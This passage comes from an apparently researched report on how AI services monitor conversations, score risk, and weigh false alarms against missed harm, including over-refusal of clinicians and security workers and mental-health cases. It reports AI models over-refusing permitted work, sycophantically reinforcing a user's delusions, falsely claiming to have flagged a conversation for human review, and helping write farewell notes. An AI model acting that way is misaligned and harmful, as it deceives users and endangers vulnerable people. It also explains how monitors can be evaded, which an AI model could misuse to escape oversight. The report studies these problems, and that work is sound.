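Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, partly because of how timing was scored. The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent committed to it. The scoring window starts with the agent's message, so these flags received no credit, although a warning before the agent acts would be useful to a service. Counting only flags on the agent's messages raised this monitor's interval score from 16.6% to 41.0%.

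Pramod and colleagues also inspected 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or researching a target, which the labelling rules excluded. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late. Only one flag had no good reason. Most of the flags were responses to something real, and it is not at all obvious that a service should wait until the agent decides to send the email.

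For prompt injections, what the monitor judged mattered more than how much it read. A monitor judging the purpose of the whole conversation scored an AUROC of 0.521, barely better than guessing, because the malicious instruction also appears in transcripts where the agent ignores it. Judging the agent's current action instead, with the same history, raised the AUROC to 0.985 and put the first flag inside the window, which was usually only two messages long, in 94.9% of cases.

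Refusals were a problem even for monitors that judged actions. In one set of transcripts, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so it never did anything harmful. With most of the models, full-history monitors that judged the current action still flagged between 28% and 58% of these transcripts, always or nearly always because of something before the refusal. Monitors that judged the purpose of the tasks usually flagged more than 80%, and most scored the refusal itself at least 8 out of 10 for maliciousness. These flags are false alarms if the system is deciding whether to stop the agent, which has already refused, but they may be justified if a reviewer is deciding whether to look at the account, because the user did pursue something harmful.

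### A guarantee against stopping too late

Neither study promises how many future attacks its monitor will stop in time. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, offer a stopping rule with such a promise. It takes any score of how dangerous the conversation looks so far and stops the conversation when the score reaches a threshold. If b is the first reply it blocks and t* is now the first unsafe reply, the rule guarantees

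P(b ≤ t*) ≥ γ

for a new attack, where the designer chooses γ, for example 95%.

The designer sets the threshold using n earlier attacks in which someone has marked the first unsafe reply, choosing the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them in time. With 60 attacks and γ = 95%, it must have stopped at least 58. The method assumes that the new attack comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If so, when all n + 1 attacks are ranked by how strict the threshold must be to stop them, the new attack is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it will seldom be among the few that get through.

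The guarantee covers attacks that the system stops too late, but not early blocks or false alarms, so a system that ends every conversation before the first reply satisfies it. The rule does exactly this when there are too few labelled attacks for any threshold to meet the condition, which for γ = 95% means fewer than 19.

The number of harmless users the rule stops depends on the quality of the score. Zhang and colleagues combined existing classifiers with a measure of how much the latest message or reply differs from typical harmless text. When they set the threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations, 19.8% of the attacks in one human-written set still succeeded, compared with 31.4% for the best ordinary classifier. The measure may make the rule more likely to stop specialists such as toxicologists, because their questions also differ from most people's.

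A service can also decide whether to intervene before the assistant drafts a reply, which saves computation. On the same set, 61.6% of attacks got a malicious question past the monitor when it decided this early. That figure includes questions the assistant would have refused, so it isn't directly comparable with 19.8%. When the researchers instructed the assistant to comply more readily, the gap between the two rates shrank from 42 percentage points to 11, which suggests that refusals account for much of it.

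The guarantee depends on the assumption that future attacks resemble past ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the guarantee on attack strategies missing from the earlier examples, and it held in most cases but not all. Attackers who learn how the monitor works have good reason to switch to strategies the examples don't cover.

### Can anyone identify the sufficient turn?

Shen and colleagues' definition of t* assumes a known harmful goal, but the user's goal is unknown during live monitoring. They avoid this problem in their data by setting t* to ∞ for every harmless conversation, without checking whether the answers in those conversations would also enable harm. A security student and an attacker could therefore collect the same answers, and their identical transcripts would have opposite labels. A service could instead compare every conversation with a fixed list of prohibited capabilities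 and ignore the user's purpose. The same transcript would then always get the same verdict, but the monitor would also stop professionals who need the complete answer for their work.

The definition also requires a capable user but doesn't specify how much that user already knows. Suppose a procedure has five parts and the assistant explains one per turn. A novice needs all five, so t* is 5. A trained chemist who already knows the last three has enough at turn 2. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the turn can vary with the attacker's knowledge. A cautious service could assume that every user is an expert, but it would then block earlier and stop more harmless people. A monitor also can't detect whether the attacker has found the missing part in a textbook or got it from another model.

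Finally, someone has to judge when the information is sufficient. In Shen and colleagues' data, the first positive verdict sets the label, which is the maximum rule again. If a grader has an independent 5% chance of wrongly calling each insufficient turn sufficient, the chance of a premature label over four such turns is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Shen and colleagues' second check should remove many of these errors, but not the ones that both models make. They don't report how often the models disagreed.

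Pramod and colleagues report agreement on a related question, which message contains the first concretely harmful action. Two runs of the same model chose the same message in 37 of 40 transcripts. A model from another company agreed with the first in only 27 of 40. Most disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, not where it happened. If competent graders can't agree on the exact message, a monitor that misses it by one or two messages may be as good as the labels allow.

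This uncertainty is a reason to use milder interventions as well as blocks. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a monitor that reads each new message before the assistant answers and gives the assistant feedback to steer it towards a safe reply. If the monitor reacts a turn too soon, a harmless user may get a more cautious answer but can continue the conversation.

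## What false alarms cost ordinary users

How sure a service should be before it intervenes depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. One overcautious answer does little harm to a harmless user, but closing their account may take away a tool they need for work.

### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a conversation is harmful, given everything the service knows about it. Let C_false be the cost of acting against a harmless user and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a harmful one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the service acts, its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_false. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p·C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

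p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

How sure a service should be before it blocks a reply depends only on the ratio between the harm of allowing a bad reply and the harm of blocking a good one. An obscene joke on a service that forbids them may be no worse than a wrongly blocked reply, so the service should be more than 50% sure before it blocks one. If helping with a phishing email is 99 times as bad as wrongly blocking a reply, the threshold falls to 1%. If helping with a mass-casualty weapon is a million times as bad, it falls to about one in a million.

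A single threshold for all three kinds of harm would work badly. At 1%, the service would stop as many as 99 harmless users for each obscene joke, while letting through a conversation with a one in 200 chance of helping someone build a weapon. At one in a million, it would block almost everything, because few conversations have so low a probability of containing an obscene joke. The service needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm, and a real probability to compare with it rather than a raw turn score.

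Suppose the threshold for blocking is a one-in-a-million probability of harm, and one biology conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to make a weapon. The probability of harm is then above the threshold before the classifier reads anything, so under the rule it should block all biology. Anthropic did nearly that when it launched Claude Fable 5. Even after the August update, the classifier still blocks a band of requests that are very likely benign, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Retraining the classifier can narrow this band, but as long as C_miss is enormous, some of it will remain by design.

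C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If only one would-be attacker in a thousand could use the answer, C_miss is a thousand times smaller and the threshold about a thousand times higher. Nobody can measure these quantities well, and a designer can justify almost any amount of blocking by assuming a large enough disaster. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to make such assumptions explicit. It rates each request on five properties: two related to harm, two related to defensive benefit, and technical complexity. One of the defensive properties is how often legitimate users are expected to make the request, which affects both p and the total harm from refusing.

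### A million conversations

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, 100 of them attacks, and its detector performs as well as Corll's formula did in testing. At 90.8% recall, it catches about 91 attacks. At a false positive rate of 1.20% per conversation, it also flags about 12,000 harmless conversations. Only 91 of roughly 12,100 flags, or 0.75%, are correct.

Corll reports that 81.5% of flags were correct and concludes that the phrase patterns are specific enough for production use. That figure depends on how common attacks were in the test set, where they made up 588 of 10,654 conversations (5.5%). A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by the likelihood ratio, 0.908/0.012, or about 76. In the test, the odds started at about 1 to 17 and rose to 4.4 to 1. Among the million conversations, the same ratio applies, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise only to about 1 to 132.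 The likelihood ratio carries over to a new service if its conversations resemble those in the test, but the share of correct flags changes with how common attacks are.

By the cost rule, acting on every flag is worthwhile here only if a missed attack does more than 132 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table shows the same calculation for lower false positive rates, with recall unchanged.

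| False positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Cost ratio needed to act on every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20% per conversation | 12,000 | 0.75% | 132 |
| 0.05% per conversation | 500 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 0.05% per message, 10 messages each | 5,000 | 1.8% | 55 |

The last two rows show how far off an estimate can be when the units are confused. The 0.05% that Anthropic reports for its newer classifiers is a rate per query. A planner who read it as a rate per conversation would expect 500 false alarms per million conversations but get about 5,000, if errors are independent and each conversation has ten messages.

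Small tests can't establish very low false-alarm rates. Mishra and colleagues ran their detectors on about 1,000 harmless chats that ChatGPT users had shared, with thresholds set to catch 90% of the attacks in their synthetic benchmark. CRA-Net flagged 11.6% of the chats with the threshold from the original benchmark and 20.0% with the threshold from the reworded version. The hand-weighted sum and the variant of CRA-Net trained to ignore the type of attack flagged none. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% would flag none of 1,000 chats about one time in 20, and it would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The researchers had also removed chats containing known unsafe keywords, which excluded many of the users most likely to set off a detector.

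### Who gets flagged

False alarms repeatedly affect people whose work or problems involve the same words as misuse, such as fiction writers. Corll's formula also wrongly flagged people who were discussing what AI systems can do.

Clinicians are another such group. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten of them (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests from users who wrote as clinicians. Claude Fable 5 refused three others (0.5%), all about neurodegeneration, and the remaining 18 models refused none. These rates are low, but the models refused the same conversations again when the researchers resubmitted them, so a psychiatrist with such a question can't get past the refusal just by asking again.

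Fable 5's early biology safeguards affected far more people. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested the model before the August update. It refused 17.4% of questions from a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam, and 92% of those refusals came from the exam's basic-science stage. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest rare diseases that fit a list of symptoms. The original prompt described the model as assisting a specialist physician. When the researchers removed that description and asked neutrally, the model still refused 1,011 of the 1,115. GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused none of these requests. Anthropic has since narrowed the safeguards and says that questions about symptoms and lab results should now trigger them much less often.

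Security work has the same problem, because defenders have to talk about attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts that students sent while defending live systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them. They also refused students more often when the students said they were authorised (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Harder requests might explain part of that gap, but removing the claims of authorisation from the same prompts lowered the rate to 13.7%. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

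People who ask about their own safety often have to describe the danger in detail. Someone who suspects that a former partner has put spyware on their phone needs to ask how it works and where it hides, and the former partner would ask the same questions. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), two medical safety classifiers flagged 16% and 45% of 100 harmless prompts. The prompts came from XSTest, whose questions are meant to sound dangerous. Ordinary patients should therefore see fewer false alarms than the study projects, though those with alarming questions may not. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health support, warns that a refusal can add to a person's distress and make it harder for them to reach care.

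### Does one refusal lead to another?

A wrongful refusal does more harm if the user can't undo it, or if it makes later refusals more likely. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied whether users can undo a refusal, using 398 requests that look harmful but have a harmless purpose, such as a marketing student asking how to imitate a celebrity's account. They wrote a checklist of the information each user needed, simulated different ways of following up, and tested 14 models.

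The first reply covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the checklist, depending on the model. When users explained their purpose in later turns, the replies together covered between 37.0% and 75.2%. When users only pushed back, rephrased the request or made neutral remarks, the range was 15.3% to 49.6%. GPT-5.4's coverage, for example, rose from 31.4% to 65.4% with explanations but only to 42.8% without them. Users who explain their purpose can therefore get much of the information missing from the first reply, but they need extra turns and have to tell the service why they want to know.

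The explanations also made the replies riskier. On a five-point harmfulness scale, GPT-5.4's score rose from 1.4 to 2.7 with explanations and to 2.1 without them. Part of each increase comes from the scoring, because a conversation gets the score of its worst reply, and more replies mean more chances of a bad one. Every explanation in the test was true, but an attacker can write the same sentence about a marketing course, and a model that always accepts such explanations would help the attacker too.

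*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested whether an earlier refusal affects the next answer. Nine models received borderline questions that asked for a negative opinion about a real institution. Some conversations began with the question, and others began with an extreme request on another topic, which the models usually refused. The earlier refusal significantly reduced the share of questions answered by five models, with falls of 11.8 to 30.5 percentage points. It raised the share by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 points for Opus 4.5. The 30.5-point fall, reported for Claude Haiku 4.5, must contain an error or use a separate baseline, because that model answered only 29.8% of the questions when they came first.

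The refusal may not have caused the falls. Answering a harmless factual question first also made all nine models less willing to answer the borderline one, by 17.8 points on average. That factual question was on the same topic as the borderline one, while the refused request was on a different topic, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of a change of subject. Jordan also didn't test whether models go on to refuse plainly harmless requests.

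Earlier turns can make a model more cautious even when they are ordinary. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had AI agents complete up to 20 routine tasks, such as looking up a bank balance, before receiving a harmful request. Llama-3.1-8B avoided harmful actions in 5.7% of cases when the harmful request came first and in 57.8% after 20 routine tasks. For Qwen3-30B, the share rose from 59.1% to 79.1%. Agents that had actually carried out the earlier tasks did as well as before on two tests of ordinary tool use, so the extra caution apparently didn't spread to harmless requests. But none of the earlier tasks was sensitive, so the study can't show how one sensitive message affects the harmless requests that follow it.

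Long conversations can also cause refusals because the model loses track of what made a request acceptable. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 scenarios, such as a debate for an ethics course, each with 20 prompts that are safe within it. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four older open models tested, fully answered only a little over 60% of these prompts. It had refused 3.9% of separate safe prompts without a scenario, including partial refusals.

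The researchers present this as evidence that false refusals are worse in conversation, but some of the refusals may have been reasonable responses to missing information. After the first turn, each model received only the new prompt and up to four of its own latest replies, without the description of the scenario. Most of the prompts would be unsafe outside their scenario. A service that drops old messages to save computation can cause the same problem for a novelist if it drops their explanation of the plot before they ask for a violent scene.

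### What each response costs

A flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. The table lists six possible responses, roughly in order of what a harmless user loses.

| Response | What a harmless user loses | How the user can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Closer automated check | Some waiting time | By waiting |
| More careful answer | Detail, perhaps without noticing | By explaining the purpose |
| One blocked reply | That answer | By rewording the request |
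| Switch to a weaker model | Some quality in every later answer | By switching back, if the service allows it |
| Closed chat | The ongoing conversation | By starting a new chat |
| Account ban | All access to the service | By a successful appeal |

The cost rule extends to a choice between two responses. Suppose the milder one costs a harmless user C₁ and prevents harm worth B₁ when the user is an attacker, while the stronger one costs C₂ and prevents B₂. If the stronger response both costs more and prevents more, it is the better choice when

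p > (C₂ − C₁) / [(C₂ − C₁) + (B₂ − B₁)].

The choice between a weaker and a stronger response depends largely on how much extra harm the stronger one prevents. Suppose blocking a reply does 1 unit of harm if the user is innocent and prevents 1,000 units if the user is an attacker. A ban does 500 units of harm to an innocent user and prevents 1,200 units from an attacker, who also loses later chances to attack. Blocking is worthwhile once p, the probability that the user is an attacker, exceeds 0.1%, but the ban is better than the block only when p exceeds 71%. If the attacker can open a new account within minutes, the ban prevents little more harm than the block, and its threshold approaches 100%.

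At a probability of 0.75%, as in the million conversations above, the service should block the reply and leave the account alone. A ten-second delay for all 12,000 harmless users would take about 33 hours in total. Banning them would wrongly close 12,000 accounts.

A closer check can also make the next step more accurate. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless conversations that the first check flagged. About 82 attacks and 120 harmless conversations remain, so about 40% of the confirmed flags are correct. That figure is probably too high, because the crime writer who triggered the first check is more likely than other harmless users to trigger the second.

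How much a user loses when switched to a weaker model depends on the task. Anthropic argues that an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5, and the medical benchmarks support this. Fable 5 gave a wrong answer or none to 258 licensing-exam questions, and all three comparison models, including Opus 4.8, answered 215 of those correctly. Switching to Opus would have recovered nearly all the lost value. Users would lose more on work that only the stronger model can do, which is often why they pay for it.

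A false alarm can do further harm when the system hides its response from the user. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that deliberately weakened its answers to requests about developing frontier AI, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher who sees a refusal can ask elsewhere, but one who doesn't know the answer was weakened may spend days following bad advice or abandon a good idea. After strong criticism, Anthropic apologised and, according to a company statement quoted by Willison, made these requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8 as well.

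Harmless users may resent being switched to a more cautious model, even if it answers competently. When ChatGPT began making this switch in sensitive conversations in 2025, many subscribers were furious at losing the model they had chosen, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI do after a flag

When a request to Fable 5 is flagged, Anthropic's apps switch the conversation to an Opus model and notify the user. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic currently sends flagged biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and flagged requests about offensive hacking to Opus 4.8. If users turn automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model. Anthropic offers the same choice for requests to Opus 5 and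 Opus 5.5.

Developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface get a substitute answer only if they have asked for one in advance. Okonkwo and colleagues saw plain blocks in all 1,945 refusals they recorded and treated this as a departure from Anthropic's description of the safeguards, but it matches the default for developers. Anthropic also distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusal. Both end the reply with the same signal, but a separate field names the classifier responsible for a block. A study that counts only the signal will mix two kinds of error that the company would have to fix differently.

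A false alarm can cost money too. If a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier AI development blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for early blocks in other categories. The company says it chose these three because they have the lowest false positive rates, but a biologist whose work falls inside the safety margin may pay for many blocked requests.

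OpenAI's response can continue after the conversation ends. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes an additional automated check that delays replies to some requests about cybersecurity and biology. If the reply passes, the user receives it; otherwise, the user sees a notice that the content can't be shown. While waiting, the user may be able to retry with a faster, less capable model, but the service doesn't switch models automatically.

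A high volume of potentially risky requests can put the whole account under these checks for a time. Every request to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models then gets the extra check, even questions about holidays or spreadsheets. Activity in the coding tool Codex can also slow down ChatGPT. The period has no fixed length because new risky activity extends it, and reporting a mistake with the thumbs-down button doesn't end it. OpenAI says the notice alone doesn't mean the user has broken a rule. The checks are mild for an account-level measure, but a toxicologist or security engineer could keep extending them by doing their normal work.

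For models it rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity risk, OpenAI may temporarily limit a developer's access while it reviews suspicious activity, and it acknowledges that legitimate security work will sometimes trigger this. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing an account after pasting in security specialists' résumés that mentioned penetration testing and exploit development. The story is unverified, but it shows how words about someone else's lawful work could lead to the most serious kind of false alarm, the loss of an account.

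OpenAI and Anthropic both let some professionals apply for exemptions. OpenAI refuses fewer requests from approved security specialists, depending on the model and the level of approval, and Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A check on someone's employer is much better evidence than a claim anyone could type in a chat, so it can justify a lower estimate of p for the same request. Students, hobbyists and people being stalked have no employer to vouch for them, and they still face the ordinary threshold.

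## Long conversations with people in distress

Some conversations become dangerous even though the user wants nothing forbidden and isn't trying to get past a classifier. Someone may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts one evening, a week of bad sleep on a later day, and no longer seeing friends on another, so the evidence builds up slowly. The assistant's replies can add to the danger, for example by agreeing with a delusion.

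Such conversations are a small share of traffic, but there are many of them. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* gives OpenAI's estimates that, in a single week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show a possibly heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. If those rates still hold at a billion weekly users, they amount to 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

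In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Grin Lord, who runs the company Mpathic, says that most people at risk show it through subtle behaviour over time instead of saying so. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots missed even clear signs of a crisis, sometimes because they got sidetracked by minor details.

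### One disclosure, ten days later

Suppose two people each send a message that scores 0.8 for self-harm, followed by 199 turns over ten days that score 0.1 each. The first person was joking about a deadline, but the second was serious and in the latest turn asks for help writing a loving letter to each family member.

| Rule | Result after ten days | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.8 for both | The joke marks the first person for good |
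| Mean | 0.10 for both | The disclosure has almost no weight |
| Moving average, a = 0.5 | 0.10 for both | The disclosure fades within a few turns |
| Page's sum, k = 0.3 | 0 for both | The sum is back at zero after three ordinary turns |
| Model that reads the text | Can differ | It fails if the first message is no longer in its input |

Averaging or summing scores across messages is a mistake here because it counts ordinary messages as reassuring. Someone at risk still has to work and cook, so a question about a spreadsheet is almost as likely from them as from anyone else. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so it should hardly lower the estimate of risk. A message saying that the user has seen a doctor and feels better should lower it much more. The passage of time is also some evidence of lower risk, since a crisis can pass. The weight given to an old disclosure should therefore decrease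 with the number of days since it was made rather than the number of turns.

The service can also ask the user directly. An attacker would lie about their intentions, and some people in distress will too, but many have no reason to. For someone who was joking, the question is only a minor inconvenience.

It helps to store what a person said and when they said it, instead of a label on the person. OpenAI does roughly this with the safety notes it carries between chats. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which OpenAI describes as factual context, separate from personalization and long-term memory. A note can record that a remark was a joke about a deadline, which a risk score of 0.8 can't, though the model writing the note may also misread the joke.

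### The Brooks transcript

In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that the exchange ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Spread over a month, that is about ten hours a day. A service could detect this much use without a classifier, although some programmers probably use a chatbot for as long.

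Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the transcript with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that OpenAI's own safety classifiers repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. These classifiers, which OpenAI developed and released as part of research with MIT, check whether a reply is sycophantic (too ready to agree) or reinforces delusions in other ways. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*.

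Whether a count of flagged replies would have singled out Brooks's conversation depends on how often the same classifiers flag ordinary chats. If they found unwavering agreement in 40% of ordinary replies, the maximum rule would be useless, because 92% of ordinary chats would trigger it within five replies. But at Brooks's rate, about 17 of every 20 replies would be flagged, and if errors were independent, only about one in 21,000 ordinary chats would have 17 or more flags in 20 replies. Real errors would cluster, so a service would have to set the limit using complete ordinary chats. Still, a running count over 20 replies could have stood out very early in Brooks's million-word conversation.

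A classifier that read only Brooks's messages would have missed this evidence, because it was in the replies. The service can also act on such a count without deciding whether the user is ill, by making the assistant less agreeable. If the alarm is false, the user just gets less flattery, so under the cost rule the service can act on fairly weak evidence.

Nolan quotes Adler's view that the classifiers' signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks's own reports didn't help either. ChatGPT told him that it had raised critical flags and that people would review the conversation, but it had no way to request a review. A user who believes this may stop looking for help. When Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, it first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI told Fortune that the conversations involved an earlier version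 of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how the model responds to distress and begun encouraging breaks in long sessions.

Adler also recommends nudging users to start new chats. This could help someone like Brooks by removing the long history of delusion that the model keeps building on, but it also helps a persistent attacker by wiping the record. To keep the evidence, the service can clear most of the assistant's context while retaining its own safety record.

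Researchers have also tried judging whole conversations for emotional dependence. In *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025), a language model evaluated each dialogue five times, and the researchers compared three thresholds for combining the five verdicts. The model could detect an unhealthy attachment from either side of the dialogue, sometimes from the user's first message, though real dependence probably takes longer to show. Claude wrote all 30 test dialogues, which are far too few to estimate the false alarm rate for a problem that affects 0.15% of users.

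### The flags in the Raine case

In August 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint, as Tech Policy Press summarises it, alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 later on.

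If these figures are right, the choice of aggregation rule made little difference. Even the maximum rule with a threshold of 0.9 would have flagged the account, and 22 more messages would have confirmed the flag. The alleged failure came afterwards, when the flags led to no effective intervention. A reviewer could still have used the weekly figures to judge how urgent the case was, by comparing the person's recent messages with their earlier ones. The reviewer would also need the total number of messages, since the number of flags rises when someone writes more.

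Other counts in the case are harder to interpret. The complaint says Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line also mentions suicide, so the larger number doesn't show how many replies were harmful. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbot allegedly sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that Raine told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That count has the same weakness as the family's, because a reply that recommends help can also do harm.

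### Support and harm in the same reply

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published an evaluation of how often this problem still occurs. It tested 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them designed to be difficult cases. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

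Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining failures occurred when the user asked for help with a task. Models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes.

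A request for a letter can look harmless alone, so the model has to connect it with what the user said earlier. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Fried and Mills for *AI safety gaps* (2026) that the models often failed to make this connection even when the distress was apparent. Fried and Mills also report that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response, as when a model advises the user to seek support and then writes the text they asked for.

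If a reply contains both a farewell note and advice to call a hotline, a classifier that gives it one overall score may let the advice offset the harm, much as harmless turns lower a conversation's mean harm score. Scoring each behaviour separately avoids this, because the note then counts as harmful regardless of the advice.

The conversations averaged only about 20 messages, so the results are weak evidence of how models behave after weeks of contact. Transluce could test the older models only through the developers' interface, and they may have behaved differently in the apps people used at the time. For models it could test both ways, it found the consumer apps added resource banners but were not generally safer otherwise.

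### Alerts to parents

A service can also alert someone outside the conversation. Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can receive alerts about serious risks. OpenAI says it may send these in rare cases, when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It says that the alerts contain only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, and that parents can't read the conversations.

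After OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute held explicit conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. None produced an alert, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, which the institute takes as a sign that they depend on accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

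That explanation is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's reviewers might have recognised the accounts as tests because they were new and immediately discussed suicide. Alerts might also be rare rather than absent. If one such account in five triggered an alert, a run of 13 would still produce none about one time in 18. Either way, a parent couldn't rely on the alerts. ChatGPT itself failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports a similar gap in other research, which found chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help.

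If the institute is right, the alerts depend on accumulated evidence even when a single message is grave. An explicit statement of intent should be able to trigger an alert without weeks of history. Nolan describes a man who told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies seemed to encourage his anger before the safeguards activated, and the police shot him dead the same day. A better rule would trigger an alert when either the accumulated evidence or one very serious message reaches its own threshold.

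Lower thresholds would also cause many needless alerts. Suppose 0.15% of teenagers are at serious risk in a given week, and the system alerts the parents of 90% of them and 1% of other teenagers. Only about one alert in eight would be correct. If errors were independent from week to week, a teenager who was never at risk would have about a one in three chance of triggering at least one alert over 40 weeks. Most of these alerts might lead only to an awkward conversation, but some would expose a teenager's distress to the parent it is about.

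### People who read flagged chats

Human review before an alert can remove many of these errors, but it takes a lot of work. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.5 million people at a billion users. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 250,000 hours a week, or 6,250 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

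The aggregation rule determines which users reviewers see first. Ranking users by total flags would favour the most talkative, and ranking them by average flags per message would place someone who made one clear disclosure among 199 ordinary turns near the bottom. A reviewer would do better to start with explicit and recent statements, then look at people whose share of flagged messages is rising.

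Review also reduces users' privacy, including that of users who turn out to need no help. One former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's story compares the work to reading people's diaries. Suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe raises the same privacy concern about human moderation in eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*. People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, uses leaked documents to describe workers who read users' prompts, some very personal, to improve OpenAI's models.

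The loss of privacy can lead to missed warnings. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Because she had told only ChatGPT, an alert might have brought help. But she might also have kept silent if she had expected someone to read her messages. A test of recall on existing conversations can't measure this effect, because it leaves out the disclosures that people would stop making.

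Closing the chat or banning the account would be particularly bad for someone like her, since it would take away the only place where she was talking about it. Milder responses keep the conversation open. For example, ChatGPT switches models when a user shows signs of acute distress, which OpenAI (2025) says helps it calm the situation and point the user to crisis services.
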